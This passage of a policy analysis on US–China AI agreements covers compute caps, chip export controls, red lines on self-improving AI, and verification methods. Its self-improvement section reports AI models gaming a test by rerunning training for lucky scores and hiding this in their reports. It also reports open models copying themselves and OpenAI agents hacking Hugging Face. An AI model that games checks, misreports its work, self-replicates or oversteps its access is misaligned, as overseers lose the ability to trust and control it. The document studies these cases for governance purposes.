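At a realistic speed of 4 × 10¹⁴ operations a second each, 750 H100s would take about 39 days to reach MIRI's proposed cap of 10²⁴ FLOP, and about a year to match the main training phase of DeepSeek-V4-Pro. A Chinese company can still rent enough chips to train a modest model without triggering the licence requirement, but not enough to train a leading one in a reasonable time. The rule also adds up the chips in data centres that share work over a network, so a provider can't avoid the requirement by listing one large cluster as several small ones.

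| American limit | What it measures | What happens beyond it |
|---|---|---|
| 10²⁶ operations (January 2025, never enforced) | Training compute of a closed model | Exporting the weights needs a licence |
| 21,000 TPP (January 2026) | Speed of a single chip | Officials presume they will refuse a sale to China |
| Half of American shipments (January 2026) | Units of the same chip sent to China | Officials presume they will refuse |
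| 12 million TPP (November 2026) | Computing power a data centre provides to Chinese companies | Supplying the chips needs a licence |

None of these measures restricts how much an American company can train at home. But American officials have now written compute limits per model, per chip and per data centre, so the difficulty of drafting a cap isn't what keeps Washington from negotiating one.

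The condition about half of American shipments is a ratio, which is what negotiators would need if they ever divided compute between the two countries. It is less generous than it sounds, because it applies to each type of chip separately and American customers can also buy newer types that China cannot. In the regulation, the Bureau makes a relative-gains argument for the conditions, saying they are meant to keep China's advanced computing from exceeding American capabilities or supply.

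### How Beijing answered

Beijing was slow to accept Nvidia's H200 chips. Washington cleared roughly ten Chinese companies to buy up to 75,000 each, according to Stan (2026), in *The last Trump-Xi AI talks produced nothing. Round two*, but Chinese customs held up the chips. Li (2026), in *US licenses widen Nvidia H200 access in China, but shipments remain minimal*, reported that deliveries were still negligible in July. The first chips arrived in August, after Beijing began granting import licences case by case. James (2026), in *H200 AI GPUs finally reach China under case-by-case import licenses*, reports that the United States allowed each company up to 100,000 chips, most of which had to stay outside the mainland. But the January rule presumed that licences for chips going to Chinese companies' sites abroad would be refused, so on paper, at least, much of the allowance could not be used.

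An H200 does arithmetic about as fast as an H100, so ten companies with 75,000 each would have gained the equivalent of 750,000 H100s. Based on Epoch AI's estimates of smuggling, China has the equivalent of roughly two or three million in total, so the full allowance would have increased its stock by perhaps a third. Kress's $2.4 billion would buy about 77,000 chips at the 2025 price of an H100, or about a tenth of the allowance.

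If Beijing had wanted as much compute as possible, as soon as possible, it would have let the chips in. It seems to have cared more about keeping a market for Huawei and other Chinese chipmakers, and about not depending on a supplier that Washington could cut off. Events in November showed that the second concern was justified. Beijing's decision is some evidence that China would accept less compute for a strategic reason, but that reason was to have more of its own compute later, which a cap would prevent.

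China has also used its control of rare earths, metals that go into magnets, motors and chipmaking equipment, as leverage. In the autumn of 2025 the United States extended its trade blacklist to companies at least half owned by blacklisted firms, and China announced sweeping limits on rare-earth exports. Both sides backed down after Trump and Xi met. The Bureau of Industry and Security (2025) suspended the American rule for a year, until November 9, 2026. The wider trade truce now runs until January 10, 2027 (Ng, 2026, *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger*). BigGo Finance reports that the rare-earth dispute remained unresolved after the Shenzhen summit. Beijing learned from this that Washington will suspend an export control when China can withhold something the United States needs.

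China responded angrily to the November rule. In Xinhua's *U.S. chip export restrictions "typical economic coercion"* (2026), the foreign ministry accused Washington of interfering in trade between China and other countries, and of going against what the two sides had agreed. The commerce ministry threatened countermeasures if the United States persisted, according to Global Times' *China strongly opposes US restrictions on remote access to advanced semiconductors* (2026). Both ministries objected to the United States counting compute unilaterally, in other countries, and only for China, but not to counting compute itself.

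### Chips, money, electricity and armies

The gap in chip production is growing. Anthropic cites an analysis of company plans in which Huawei's output falls from 4 percent of Nvidia's in 2026 to 2 percent in 2027. In *Countering China's Challenge to American AI Leadership* (Chhabra 2025), Tarun Chhabra, Anthropic's head of national security, told a Senate subcommittee that the best American-designed chips were about four times as capable as China's best and that companies made perhaps a hundred times as many of them. Together, those figures would give a ratio of 400 to 1, compared with 25 to 1 for 2026 in the analysis that Anthropic used five months later. Chhabra was relying on what American officials had told Congress in mid-2025, and the later figure is probably closer to the truth.

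China's installed compute is much closer to America's, at about one-seventh, so a good deal of it must come from American-designed chips that Chinese companies bought or smuggled in. Anthropic also cites a study projecting that the United States will have about 11 times as much compute as China's AI sector if it tightens the controls.

Anthropic says Beijing has put tens of billions of dollars into AI and chips, but Chinese laboratories still have less revenue and capital than their American rivals. For comparison, OpenAI's chips at the end of 2025 were equivalent to 1.7 million H100s, which would have cost about $53 billion at that year's H100 price. OpenAI probably paid less for its chips, since newer ones do more work per dollar, but the estimate leaves out buildings and power.

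Chinese demand also shows up in the grey market. American prosecutors have charged a co-founder of the server maker Supermicro and two other people with diverting $2.5 billion of servers to China, slightly more than Nvidia's licensed sales in that last full quarter. CyberScoop's *Commerce moves to place new restrictions on sale of AI chips abroad* (2026) reports that Megaspeed, a Singapore company that rents computing power to Chinese firms, made $12 billion of deals with Nvidia, and that some of those chips may have ended up in China. Courts have not yet tested these accusations. If they are even partly true, Chinese companies have been willing to pay a lot and take serious risks to get compute.

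Electricity is the one input where China is well ahead. Chhabra told the senators that China added more than 400 gigawatts of generating capacity in 2024, over ten times what the United States added. China also keeps at least 80 percent more capacity than it needs at peak demand, while American regional grids typically keep 15 percent more. China would therefore lose its biggest advantage under a cap measured in gigawatts, like the one Albert Wenger proposed, and the United States would lose its own under a cap measured in chips.

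Both countries' armed forces want the same AI models that civilians use. Anthropic reports that China's military is buying commercial AI, including DeepSeek models that coordinate swarms of unmanned vehicles. In his testimony, Chhabra urged the US government to give its military and intelligence agencies the best systems from all the leading American laboratories. The Commerce Department cited military use as a main reason for the November rule, because a data centre that can train an advanced model for a retailer can also train one for an army.

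The same rule exempts computing for commercial recommender systems, which choose what people see on shopping and social media sites. That exemption is sensible in a trade regulation but would be troublesome in a treaty, because exempt and restricted computing use the same chips, and somebody would have to keep checking how the chips were being used.

### Why a cap runs into all this

A cap would limit compute, the area where Washington is most confident of beating China. Chhabra called access to advanced chips and chipmaking tools the "single most significant, controllable factor" that could let China close the gap. *2028* argues that tighter controls could put U.S. models 12 to 24 months ahead by 2028. It also argues that the lead reinforces itself, because more compute allows more experiments, which produce better methods.

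Anthropic has a commercial interest in this, because it competes with Chinese laboratories, says they copy its models, and would gain if they had fewer chips. (Nvidia, whose interest was the opposite, argued that giving up the Chinese market would hurt American industry.) But the government's regulations contain much the same reasoning as Anthropic's, including the need to maintain American "technological superiority".

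Anthropic also says it supports safety talks with Chinese experts, and thinks the talks will go best when the United States is far ahead. It expects that in a close race, companies will cut corners and governments will avoid rules that might slow them down. The argument has some merit, since a freeze appeals more to a country that expects to fall further behind. But the paper does not suggest that the United States should stop at a 24-month lead, so Beijing would probably see the plan as an offer to negotiate once China has lost.

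Beijing could easily present a cap as export control under another name. Chen Xia, a columnist in China's Shandong province quoted by Asia Times, wrote before the September summit that Washington wanted global AI rules that would lock other countries into permanent disadvantage. Chen also predicted "toothless risk management clauses" and no American compromise on chips, which is close to what happened. Chen doesn't speak for the government, but Beijing itself called it fearmongering when American executives proposed a slowdown, according to Stan. A slowdown by the leader is the easiest way for a follower to catch up, so either Chinese officials did not believe the Americans would stop, or they did not want to stop themselves.

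A cap like MIRI's would require each government to declare its clusters. American officials and news reports say that DeepSeek trained its latest model on chips that the United States bans from sale to China. If so, an honest Chinese declaration would list smuggled chips and help American investigators trace the sellers. Leaving those chips out would protect the smugglers, but the United States would have reason to think the declaration false and would accuse China of this at the start of the agreement.

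A full inventory would also embarrass Washington by showing how many chips got through while officials hesitated. Huang resigned as head of Nvidia days before the November rule, amid scrutiny of his ties to a former head of Megaspeed. Treasury Secretary Bessent said the Commerce Department had been late to restrict sales to the company. ABC News' *Trump administration moves to block China from indirect access* (2026) reports that Trump suggested Commerce may have delayed to avoid a "blow up" with China.

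An amnesty for declared chips would remove much of this problem. It would also require Congress to forgive the largest known evasion of its export controls as part of a deal with China, which benefited from it.

### The distillation dispute

Chinese laboratories can also use distillation to make up for a lack of chips. Anthropic accuses them of opening thousands of fraudulent accounts with American AI companies to collect the models' answers in bulk. It cites a Chinese state-owned outlet that called distillation the "back door" that the country's laboratories depend on, and a former ByteDance researcher who described it as a shortcut. In July Bessent said the administration was finding evidence that Chinese models were built on American ones, which Beijing denies.

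Asia Times attributes China's efficiency to model design as well as distillation. Some designs, including DeepSeek's, activate only part of a model for each query, and others make it attend only to the most relevant parts of a text. Chinese engineers can use such methods without access to anyone else's model. How much of the efficiency comes from each source matters a great deal to a negotiator, and the two governments have opposite incentives when they estimate it. Washington can hope to slow China by guarding its models if distillation explains most of the efficiency, but if engineering does, a compute cap restrains China less than it appears to, since Chinese companies will get more out of every permitted operation.

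A low cap would worsen the dispute. Copying the old models that American companies kept would be the quickest legal way to improve, unless the agreement also banned it. Washington would insist on a ban, so Beijing would have to accept a rule against something it denies doing and help enforce it for the benefit of American companies that already refuse to sell to Chinese ones. In September 2025, for example, Anthropic closed its services to companies with majority Chinese ownership. Existing American law may not clearly forbid such copying. Anthropic has asked Congress to clarify that distillation attacks are illegal, and a House committee has unanimously approved a bill on the subject.

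### What could change the calculation

Chip controls and AI spending support the common view that a compute cap is very hard to agree on. But they reflect how the United States and China act under present conditions, some of which could change.

A cap as low as MIRI's would restrain the United States most because it is ahead, so Beijing ought to find it attractive. But this would matter only if Chinese leaders expected to fall further behind without a deal and believed that the United States would stop. Huawei's falling share supports the first belief, and Xi told the Politburo in April 2025 that China must "face up to the gap" in core AI technologies. The second belief is harder to justify because Washington allowed H200 sales in January and they had ended by November. This explains only why Beijing might agree, and Washington would still have to fear the technology enough to give up more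 than its rival.

Washington could also offer chips in exchange for China's agreement. It has already traded the blacklist export rule for rare earths, and it allowed H200 sales in return for a tariff and better relations. Chen lists access to technology and easier export controls among the issues China truly cares about. Anthropic quotes an executive at one large Chinese cloud company who described the effect of supplying controlled American chips as "huge, really huge".

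If China could not train larger models, it could still use more chips to run the models it has. Zhu Min, a former deputy governor of China's central bank, thinks the country's advantage lies in having more factories and more ways to use AI. He told a World Economic Forum panel in June that it was never in building the largest model. A limit on training combined with plentiful chips for everyday use would suit that strategy well, and it would leave American companies free to sell both chips and services.

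For the trade to work, Beijing would have to want American chips more than it wants a protected market for its own. Its treatment of the H200 suggests that it doesn't, or at least that it wants a better chip, supplied for longer. Beijing would also have to trust the supply to last beyond one president's term, and Washington would have to believe that chips sold for running models would not be used to train them.

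The last possibility is that the race becomes too expensive. If AI companies' shares fell far enough, or their revenue disappointed for long enough, executives might welcome a limit that let them stop spending without falling behind their rivals. American companies depend on investors for much of their money, so a prolonged slump would shrink the advantage in capital that Anthropic counts on. That would make a freeze more attractive to Washington and less attractive to Beijing. A slump could lead to a cap only if it hurt both countries at about the same time and neither government rescued its companies with public money. Military demand makes a rescue likely. An agreement that rested only on high costs would also lose its purpose as soon as chips got cheaper.

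### Who at home would support a cap

Nearly all the pressure in Congress is for tighter limits on China, which does not imply support for limits on AI. The House has passed a bill to extend export controls to remote access. Senators have proposed letting Congress review licences for advanced chips, having the Commerce Department track where chips go, and forcing allies such as the Netherlands and Japan to match American restrictions on China's chipmakers. Morrison Foerster noted that observers expected intense oversight of the administration's handling of chip diversion. These lawmakers might like a cap's limits on China, but they would probably oppose any version that allowed more chip sales to China.

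Trump gave no sign of wanting a compute cap. On the day of the Shenzhen summit, he said that he opposed strong regulations that would suppress AI and that he would not allow them, according to BigGo Finance. In July he had called AI a race and said that "whoever wins that race is probably going to win."

Trump also has easier deals to pursue. George Chen of The Asia Group told Ng that farm trade was much simpler to advance than AI or chip controls, and that a farm deal could help Trump after his party's losses in the midterm elections, particularly in farming states. Soybean farmers notice when China buys more, whereas a compute cap would pay no one directly and chipmakers, cloud companies and their shareholders would lose money immediately.

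Electricity bills could lead some people to support building data centres more slowly. Chhabra warned senators that American data centres may run short of power, and said that families and small businesses should not bear an unfair share of the cost. Residents who object to a new data centre over their bills would be useful but not very dependable allies for a cap, because cheaper power or a site in another state would meet their objection without reducing the country's compute.

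In China the more important division is between companies that use chips and companies that make them. Executives at leading AI laboratories have said that a shortage of compute is holding them back, and they would gain from access to American chips. Huawei and other domestic chipmakers gain when those chips are unavailable. So far Beijing has mostly sided with the chipmakers. Zhu expects factory owners and equipment installers to profit most from AI, and a cap on training might not bother them much, since they need cheap, reliable models more than the most advanced ones. MIRI's version of the cap would hurt the chipmakers, which Beijing has spent years trying to build up, because it would restrict research into better chips.

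## What work on self-improving AI shows about red lines

When scientists meeting in Beijing in March 2024 drew the red line against unapproved self-improvement, AI systems did little AI research, so developers would have given up almost nothing by observing it. AI systems now do a good deal of that research, and OpenAI has set a target date for building an automated researcher.

### How much AI research AI already does

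Companies call the end point recursive self-improvement, which Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* defines as an AI system designing and developing its own successor fully autonomously. Anthropic wrote in June 2026 that this had not happened yet, but that the company was delegating a growing share of its development work to its models.

Anthropic estimates that its model Claude led 26 percent of the company's AI research and development in August 2026, up from under 1 percent in February, according to The Rundown AI's *OpenAI says agents finish nearly half of tasks* (2026). Claude leads a task when it completes most of the work from a broad prompt while a person supervises. Anthropic weights tasks by human working time and relies partly on Claude's own ratings, so the estimate is better evidence of a steep rise than of the exact share.

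OpenAI measures how often its agents succeed at tasks from researchers. In October, with nobody stepping in, they finished 46 percent of tasks that would take a person two to four hours, up from 23 percent in March. On tasks of four to eight hours, success rose from 13 to 35 percent. Researchers also changed which tasks they delegated, so some of the improvement may come from choosing more suitable ones. The agents' skills are also uneven. Udinmwen (2026) reported in *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* that they succeeded at 79 percent of checks on training runs but failed at 75 percent of complex coding tasks for running finished models.

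In September, OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) announced that the company had an automated "research intern" that can carry out well-defined tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. OpenAI expects to have an automated AI researcher by March 2028. People at the company still choose the research priorities, and high-level planning makes up only a tiny part of what the agents write.

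METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models, spent 11 weeks at Anthropic studying whether AI assistance speeds up AI progress. It estimated that Anthropic's models were improving on well-defined tasks at 1.9 times their earlier pace. That estimate ranges from 1.1 to 2.9 depending on how METR analyses the tests, and falls to 1.4 if other companies' models are included (Lorica, *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*, 2026). METR tentatively attributes about 80 percent of the acceleration to AI assistance. Outsiders can't check much of this, because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence behind METR's report to avoid helping other developers (*Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026*, 2026).

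A small experiment suggests the same. METR randomly assigned people one of two Claude models and gave them eight hours to make a training program run faster. METR's *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026) reports that those with the newer model needed about 4.4 hours to match what the others achieved in eight.

In all these cases, people still chose the goals. Epoch AI tested whether models could manage without people. In *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?*, Owen and Bye (2026) gave two models 3,000 hours of chip time each and asked them to invent a training method as good as one that human researchers had recently published and neither model had seen. OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol achieved 15 percent of the human method's gain, after an adjustment for its slower training. Anthropic's Fable 5 achieved no real improvement. Newer models that probably knew the human method from their training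 data still failed to match it.

This was one task, and models have improved quickly, but other evidence supports the same conclusion. AI as Normal Technology's *AI agents can't yet do open-ended AI research* reached it from two case studies, and argues that most tests cover only narrow tasks with answers that are easy to check. Google's own assessment, quoted by the forecasting company FutureSearch, is that its Gemini 4 Argon model has not reached either of Google's warning levels for automated AI research. So AI now does much of the work in AI research but makes few of the decisions, and it probably could not yet keep improving itself for long without people.

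### What Chinese laboratories want

Z.ai (formerly Zhipu), whose chief executive signed the Beijing red lines, has said it is working towards a "fully self-training" model. The red lines require human approval and assistance when an AI system improves itself. A person could approve a training run that the model then carried out alone, but it is hard to see what people would assist with if the model did all of its own training.

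Yao Shunyu, who left OpenAI and became Tencent's chief AI scientist, told a forum in Beijing in January 2026 that models had already begun to learn by themselves and that he expected the change to be gradual. If he is right, neither government will have an obvious moment to invoke a ban.

Chinese companies may gain less than American ones from automating their research. Anthropic expects that once AI does the research, available compute alone will determine the pace of progress, and the United States has about seven times as much compute as China. China has many good engineers but few chips, so it would lose ground if chips could replace engineers. This gives China a reason to want this red line and the United States a reason to hesitate.

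Goldstein (2026), in *Why Anthropic Is Sounding the Alarm on the Next Generation of AI*, doubts that China would join a global pause on AI development. He thinks Beijing is determined to erase the American lead in compute and is interested in safeguards largely as a way to blunt the American edge. That would be a bad sign for a general pause but less of an obstacle to this red line, since a government that wanted to blunt the American edge could do so by signing it, if American companies then kept to it.

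### Three ways to approve an improvement

How much companies would give up under the ban depends on what counts as human approval and assistance. Suppose both governments sign the Beijing sentence unchanged, and a company then does one of three things.

**A human approves each new model.** Engineers and AI agents build and test a model together, and a named person decides whether to use it in building the next one. This is close to how OpenAI describes its work today, where people judge which results to pursue and decide whether to scale up, pause or release a system. Almost any reader of the red line would say it allows this, because people have both approved and assisted. If the red line requires only this, the leading companies would not have to change anything they do.

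**A human approves a month-long automated programme.** The research director approves a goal and a budget on the first of the month. Each week the agents produce a better model, which then takes over the work. By the end of the month, the third model, which no person has examined, has built the fourth. The company's lawyers would argue that the director explicitly approved the programme and that engineers assisted by setting it up. A stricter reader would answer that nobody can approve a model three weeks before another model designs it. OpenAI's plan for 2028 is an automated researcher that works "under human supervision" and enables repeated improvements. It could turn out to be either this case or the previous one.

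**A human approves in name only.** Somebody signs for every change but has no time to understand it. The leading companies may be moving towards this. The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude writes 80% of its own code* reports that human code review has become the bottleneck at Anthropic. In October, the average OpenAI researcher's agents ran for a combined total of about 46 hours each day, or 5.7 eight-hour workdays. A researcher who spent a full eight-hour day checking that work would have about ten minutes for each hour of it.

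Checking is also hard because the agents' own reports can mislead. In Epoch AI's test, both models repeated nearly identical training runs until chance produced a better score, and one described this in its notes as "purely to fish for better checkpoints". That model's report mentioned the repeats only in passing, and the other's left them out. Neither method worked as its report described, so a manager who relied on the report could have approved the method by mistake.

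| What the company does | If approval of a plan is enough | If someone must understand and approve each model |
|---|---|---|
| Tests and approves each new model | Allowed | Allowed |
| Approves a month of automated work in advance | Allowed | Banned |
| Signs for each change without checking it | Probably allowed | Banned |

If one government wrote the first reading into its law and the other wrote the second, both could truthfully say they had kept the agreement. The country with the looser law would develop AI faster. The stricter country would then have to loosen its own law to match or allege a breach that the text would not clearly support. It isn't obvious which country would be stricter. China's government can quickly impose detailed duties on its companies, but it could also treat an official's stamp on a yearly plan as approval.

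The companies' own promises use another test, which is human oversight. Anthropic's chief science officer, Kaplan (2026), wrote on December 4 in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* that "we must avoid recursive self-improvement without human oversight". A company that watched its agents all month and could stop them at any time would be exercising oversight, even if nobody had approved the third model or helped to build it. *Anthropic details practical metrics to help monitor the speed of AI development* (Wheatley, 2026) reports that Anthropic also distinguishes AI that "collaborates" from AI that "leads" by making more consequential decisions, such as which direction research should take. Negotiators could borrow that distinction and require people to choose the direction. That rule would be clearer, but it would still allow the month-long programme if a person had picked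 the topic.

Even a precise red line needs somebody to decide when a company has crossed it. Anthropic has set itself an early-warning threshold for automated research. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed with the company that the risk of catastrophe from its July models was low, but thought it plausible that the models had already crossed that threshold. METR had extensive private data and Anthropic's cooperation, but still could not reach a firmer conclusion about the threshold.

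### Copies are easier to count

A working copy of a model is easy to recognise, but companies make such copies routinely. An agent given a large job may split it among dozens of helpers, some running the same model. Under a strict reading, every helper could count as an unapproved copy. A more sensible reading would cover only copies on computers that the owner does not control or did not mean to use, and banning those would hardly burden companies.

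Open models complicate this. A user might download one, rent a server and tell the model to stay online whatever happens. If the server fails and the model copies itself to a second one, the user has approved the aim but not the copy, and the company that published the model has approved neither. The month-long programme raises the same problem on a larger scale.

Researchers at Fudan University reported in December 2024 that two open models, Meta's Llama 3.1 and Alibaba's Qwen 2.5, had made working copies of themselves in 50 and 90 percent of trials, respectively. If the Beijing red line bans the ability itself, both models were already over it nine months after scientists drew it. Neither government banned them. In April 2025, Alibaba released the larger Qwen3, and OpenAI revised its safety framework, listing autonomous replication as a subject for further research rather than a danger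 that requires safeguards. Chinese institutions responded more visibly, with the Shanghai AI Laboratory's red lines in July 2025 and the official framework's advice on emergency controls in September, but no Chinese rule removed a model from circulation.

When a result suggested that models had crossed a red line on replication, developers and governments treated the result as something to study. This is the closest there has been to a trial of such a red line, though developers could fairly say that copying files is much easier than escaping from a secured data centre, and that nobody was in danger.

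### Why the ban could become as costly as a cap

Under the Beijing wording, the cost of the red line is the time that people take to approve and assist. That cost grows as machines get faster, even if the rule never changes:

share of pace lost = review time ÷ (machine time + review time)

| Machine time per improvement | Human review | Share of pace lost |
|---|---|---|
| 4 weeks | 1 week | 20% |
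| 1 week | 1 week | 50% |
| 1 day | 1 week | 88% |

The numbers are only an illustration. Companies would review some of the work anyway, and agents could start on the next model while people examined the last one. But if automated research becomes as fast as its developers hope, a serious review of each model would eventually take up most of the time between models. A company that skipped the review could then move eight times as fast as one that did it.

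A ban on all AI assistance would already slow AI development substantially. If METR is right that AI accounts for about 80 percent of the acceleration at Anthropic, then without AI the company would improve its models at roughly 1.2 times its old pace, compared with 1.9 times now. After a year, it would be four or five months behind where it would otherwise have been. The entire American lead over China is four to eight months on most measures. The Beijing red line allows this assistance as long as people approve it and take part, which is a large part of why the red line seems likely to slow development so little.

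A government would be most tempted to cheat when it thought it was close to a breakthrough. Anthropic has written that the "incentive to defect quietly is enormous", since a developer that secretly kept working during a pause might gain a lead. Goldstein quotes this and thinks Anthropic still understates how hard control would be. With a red line, the temptation would come late, when the stakes were high and the two governments had little time to settle the matter.

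(Choosing a cap would not spare negotiators the problem of defining self-improvement. Epoch AI's test used about 4 × 10²¹ FLOP per model, if its chips were H100s, which is less than half the level at which MIRI's draft would start to require approval, so only the draft's restrictions on research could catch such work. Scher (2026), in *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research*, leaves open exactly which research governments would prohibit, and guesses that effort in the prohibited areas would fall to between 1 and 10 percent of its earlier level.)

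### Why both governments might keep it anyway

Defenders of the red line can reply that unapproved self-improvement is dangerous first to whoever owns the system. A narrow ban on it would require a government to give up systems that might stop obeying it, whereas a compute cap would require it to give up computing power it could have controlled and used. Beijing would have reason to refuse such a system even if Washington built one, much as each country has reason not to let a machine launch its nuclear weapons. The *Qiushi* essay's warning about AI escaping human constraints suggests that at least some people in the Party share this concern. OpenAI, which stands to gain as much as anyone from automated research, admits that it does not yet know how to reach full self-improvement safely.

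OpenAI's behaviour last summer gives this reply some support. After its agents hacked Hugging Face in July, the company paused one kind of training on its latest models for two weeks while it tightened security. *OpenAI details how AI is accelerating its own work* (Kahn, 2026) reports that the company's chief scientist later called for an industry slowdown and mandatory safety rules. No treaty required the pause, and OpenAI's rivals did not have to stop. But the pause was short, came after the damage, and was a much smaller sacrifice than giving up a month of automated research that seemed to be going well.

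A narrow ban also leaves the chips free for other work. In August OpenAI put extra restrictions on its Astra model, and in the following week the chips assigned to models of that class fell by 59 percent. Other models took up about 85 percent of what Astra had lost. *How Should the US Prepare for Increasingly Automated AI R&D?*, from the Washington think tank IFP, proposes using this flexibility by setting thresholds for risky automated research. If a company passed one, the government would encourage it to shift chips and staff to other work, such as developing new uses for AI. A cap on the total number of chips would not allow this substitution. Under a narrow ban, though, a company could also move its chips from a restricted model to a slightly different one and continue much the same research.

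The reply is convincing for a system that improves itself against its owner's wishes or without the owner's knowledge, because no government would want one. It is much weaker for the month-long programme, where the director believes she is in control, the results look good, and her rival may be doing the same. A ban that stops only runaway systems is likely to require governments to give up little. A ban that requires people to understand each model before it builds the next could require them to give up as much as a cap would, but it would also do more to prevent a gradual loss of control.

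### What would settle the question

The best test will come when a company has a working automated programme that people cannot keep up with. If the company slows the programme down while a rival continues, the fear of losing control is stronger than sceptics think. If it shortens reviews or reduces oversight to a monthly signature, the red line is becoming a formality. The share of work that AI leads isn't enough to show which is happening, because Anthropic's share could rise from 26 to 80 percent whether its engineers examined every model or none. The time people spend on each decision, and how often they say no, would be more informative.

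Reviewing might also get faster. If AI tools helped people find faults in new models as quickly as other AI systems built them, the share of pace lost to review would stop growing, and a strict red line could stay practical. There is reason to doubt this, at least for now, because reviewers would be relying on the same kinds of model that wrote the misleading reports in Epoch AI's work.

Governments will reveal their own view when they draft the text. If officials ask to exempt military laboratories, or to drop the requirement for human assistance as the organisers of the Global Call have already done, it would mean they had begun to consider what the promise would make them give up. If the two countries wrote a shared ruling on the month-long programme before either had one running, that would be much better evidence that they meant to keep the promise than another statement in favour of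 human control.

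## Whether either limit could be checked

The United States and China would each want evidence that the other was keeping an agreement on AI. Each would also have to provide similar evidence about itself, which rivals have usually found harder than asking for it.

### Why arms control is rare

Two rivals that build up their weapons often spend a great deal of money and end with much the same balance of power as before. Both would do better to agree on that balance and save the money, but they seldom do. The usual explanation is that each fears the other will cheat in secret. Coe and Vaynman (2019), in *Why Arms Control Is So Rare*, think this is incomplete, because a country could always admit enough inspectors to prove that it wasn't cheating. The difficulty is that inspectors could also learn things useful to an attacker, since a visit to confirm that a base holds no banned missiles may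 also show how to attack the base.

An agreement therefore has to meet two conditions. Inspection must reveal enough to make cheating a bad bet, but not so much that the inspecting country would rather exploit what it has learned than keep the agreement. Coe and Vaynman write the first condition as an inequality. Slightly simplified, it is:

(p + d × (1 − p)) × S ≥ p × G − k

Here p is the chance that a short spell of cheating produces the forbidden weapon, and d is the chance that the other side detects an attempt that hasn't yet succeeded. S is what the two countries together save by having an agreement, G is what the cheater gains from success, and k is what the attempt costs. The left side is the cheater's expected loss when the agreement collapses, and the right side is the expected profit from cheating.

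How much checking an agreement needs depends heavily on how tempting it is to cheat. Suppose S is 10, G is 50 and k is 1. If p is 10 percent, d has to be at least 33 percent. If the cheater can work faster, so that p is 20 percent, the minimum rises to 88 percent. But if p is 10 percent and G is only 20, the agreement holds even if nobody checks.

Sometimes spies and satellites alone make d high enough for rivals to agree without inspectors. Otherwise they need inspectors, and the second condition starts to matter. If one side needs more access than the other can safely give, they make no agreement, even though both would be better off with one.

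Saddam Hussein's government in Iraq had suspended its weapons programmes by 1996, but it kept obstructing inspectors. The office responsible for hiding the programmes also guarded Saddam, and the United States was trying to have him overthrown, so a thorough inspection would have helped his enemies. Washington took the obstruction as a sign of guilt. If Beijing or Washington refused to let inspectors into a data centre, the other would likewise have to work out whether the refusal was hiding a violation or protecting something else.

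### What inspectors would learn about AI

Daley (2026), in *Proving the Negative*, applies this theory to an imagined agreement in which the United States and China declare large training runs and let each other monitor them. To confirm a run's size, inspectors might ask how many chips a data centre has, how they are connected and what they are computing. The answers would also show how quickly the inspected country can mobilise computing power, where its bottlenecks are, which buildings serve its military and how a leading laboratory organises its work.

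Testing models would expose even more valuable secrets. Inspectors might need direct access to a model's weights, and whoever obtains the weights has the model. Testing would also expose the testers' secrets. A good test of whether a model can help make a pathogen contains knowledge that no government wants to spread, and a test of a model's hacking skills reveals something about the tester's own skills.

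Coe and Vaynman expect inspections to do more harm to a country with a controlled press and many state secrets, so China would probably reveal more than the United States by letting foreigners inspect its data centres. The United States would probably risk more in model tests, because its best models are further ahead. China therefore has reason to prefer model tests, while the United States has reason to prefer data-centre inspections.

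Negotiators have sometimes found a way around this problem. When the United States and the Soviet Union discussed banning intermediate-range missiles in the early 1980s, Washington proposed inspections anywhere at any time, then realised it didn't want Soviet inspectors in its own factories. Under the 1987 treaty, American inspectors watched the exit of one Soviet missile factory with a sensor that could recognise a banned missile without revealing the technical details of permitted ones.

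Daley wants AI inspections to work like that sensor, but says nobody knows whether they could against a determined government. He also describes a vicious circle in which a country that fears spying shares less, leaving its rival less certain and more insistent on access. AI could make this worse, because software that finds violations can also find secrets in harmless-looking data. Routine reports on chip use, for example, might show how often a laboratory runs experiments.

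### Declaring and counting chips

To check a compute cap, inspectors would need to know how many chips a country has, where they are and what they are computing. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (Scher and Thiergart, 2024) and *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) cover methods for doing this in detail. Scher and Thiergart assume that the cheater is a government willing to spend billions of dollars, which is the right assumption for the United States and China.

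Chip owners would first declare their chips in a shared registry, which Scher and Thiergart think governments could set up in less than a year. Governments could track new chips from the start, since fewer than 20 factories make the most advanced ones. Existing chips are harder to track because there are millions and no central record of them.

Inspectors would then visit the declared buildings, compare a random sample of serial numbers with the registry, and install cameras to check that nobody moves the chips afterwards. This too could start within a year. Auditors might also direct a video tour remotely. *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports* (2026) includes this method and suggests trying such checks on exported American chips before relying on them for a treaty.

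A chip's rough location could also be checked without a visit. Servers in known places send the chip a message and time its reply. Signals in optical fibre travel about 200 kilometres in a millisecond, so if the round trip takes 10 milliseconds, the chip is at most 1,000 kilometres away. Each chip signs its replies with a secret digital key. If the owner extracted the key, a different chip could reply in its place. Scher and Thiergart doubt that existing chips protect their keys well enough, and expected a secure version to take two to four years.

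### Finding out what the chips compute

This is the hardest of the three steps, because training a banned model and serving a permitted one both consist of ordinary arithmetic. An inspector could tell them apart by reading the code, but the code is among a laboratory's most valuable secrets. Researchers have proposed several ways to check without having inspectors read it.

One way to check a compute cap is to re-run samples of the training. The owner records everything needed to repeat a training run, including copies of the model at intervals. Inspectors pick a few segments, repeat them in a data centre that both countries trust, and see whether the results match. The two countries would first have to build that data centre.

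Another method is to limit the connections between chips. Chips that train a model together constantly exchange large amounts of data about how to correct its parameters, while chips that answer users mostly send out text. Inspectors could therefore allow fast connections within groups of, say, 128 chips and only slow ones between groups. They would check cables and network equipment, and wouldn't need to see any code. Scher and Thiergart consider this one of the most promising near-term methods. But 128 H100s, each doing 4 × 10¹⁴ useful operations a second, would reach MIRI's cap on their own in about seven and a half months. A cap that low would need smaller groups or additional checks.

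A third option is to attach a secure processor to each chip, inside a case that destroys the chip if anyone tampers with it. The processor could record what the chip does or stop it from doing certain things. Each country would have to be sure that the other had not hidden a back door in the design.

| Method | What it would establish | Scher and Thiergart's estimate of time needed |
|---|---|---|
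| Chip registry | What the owner claims to have | Under 1 year |
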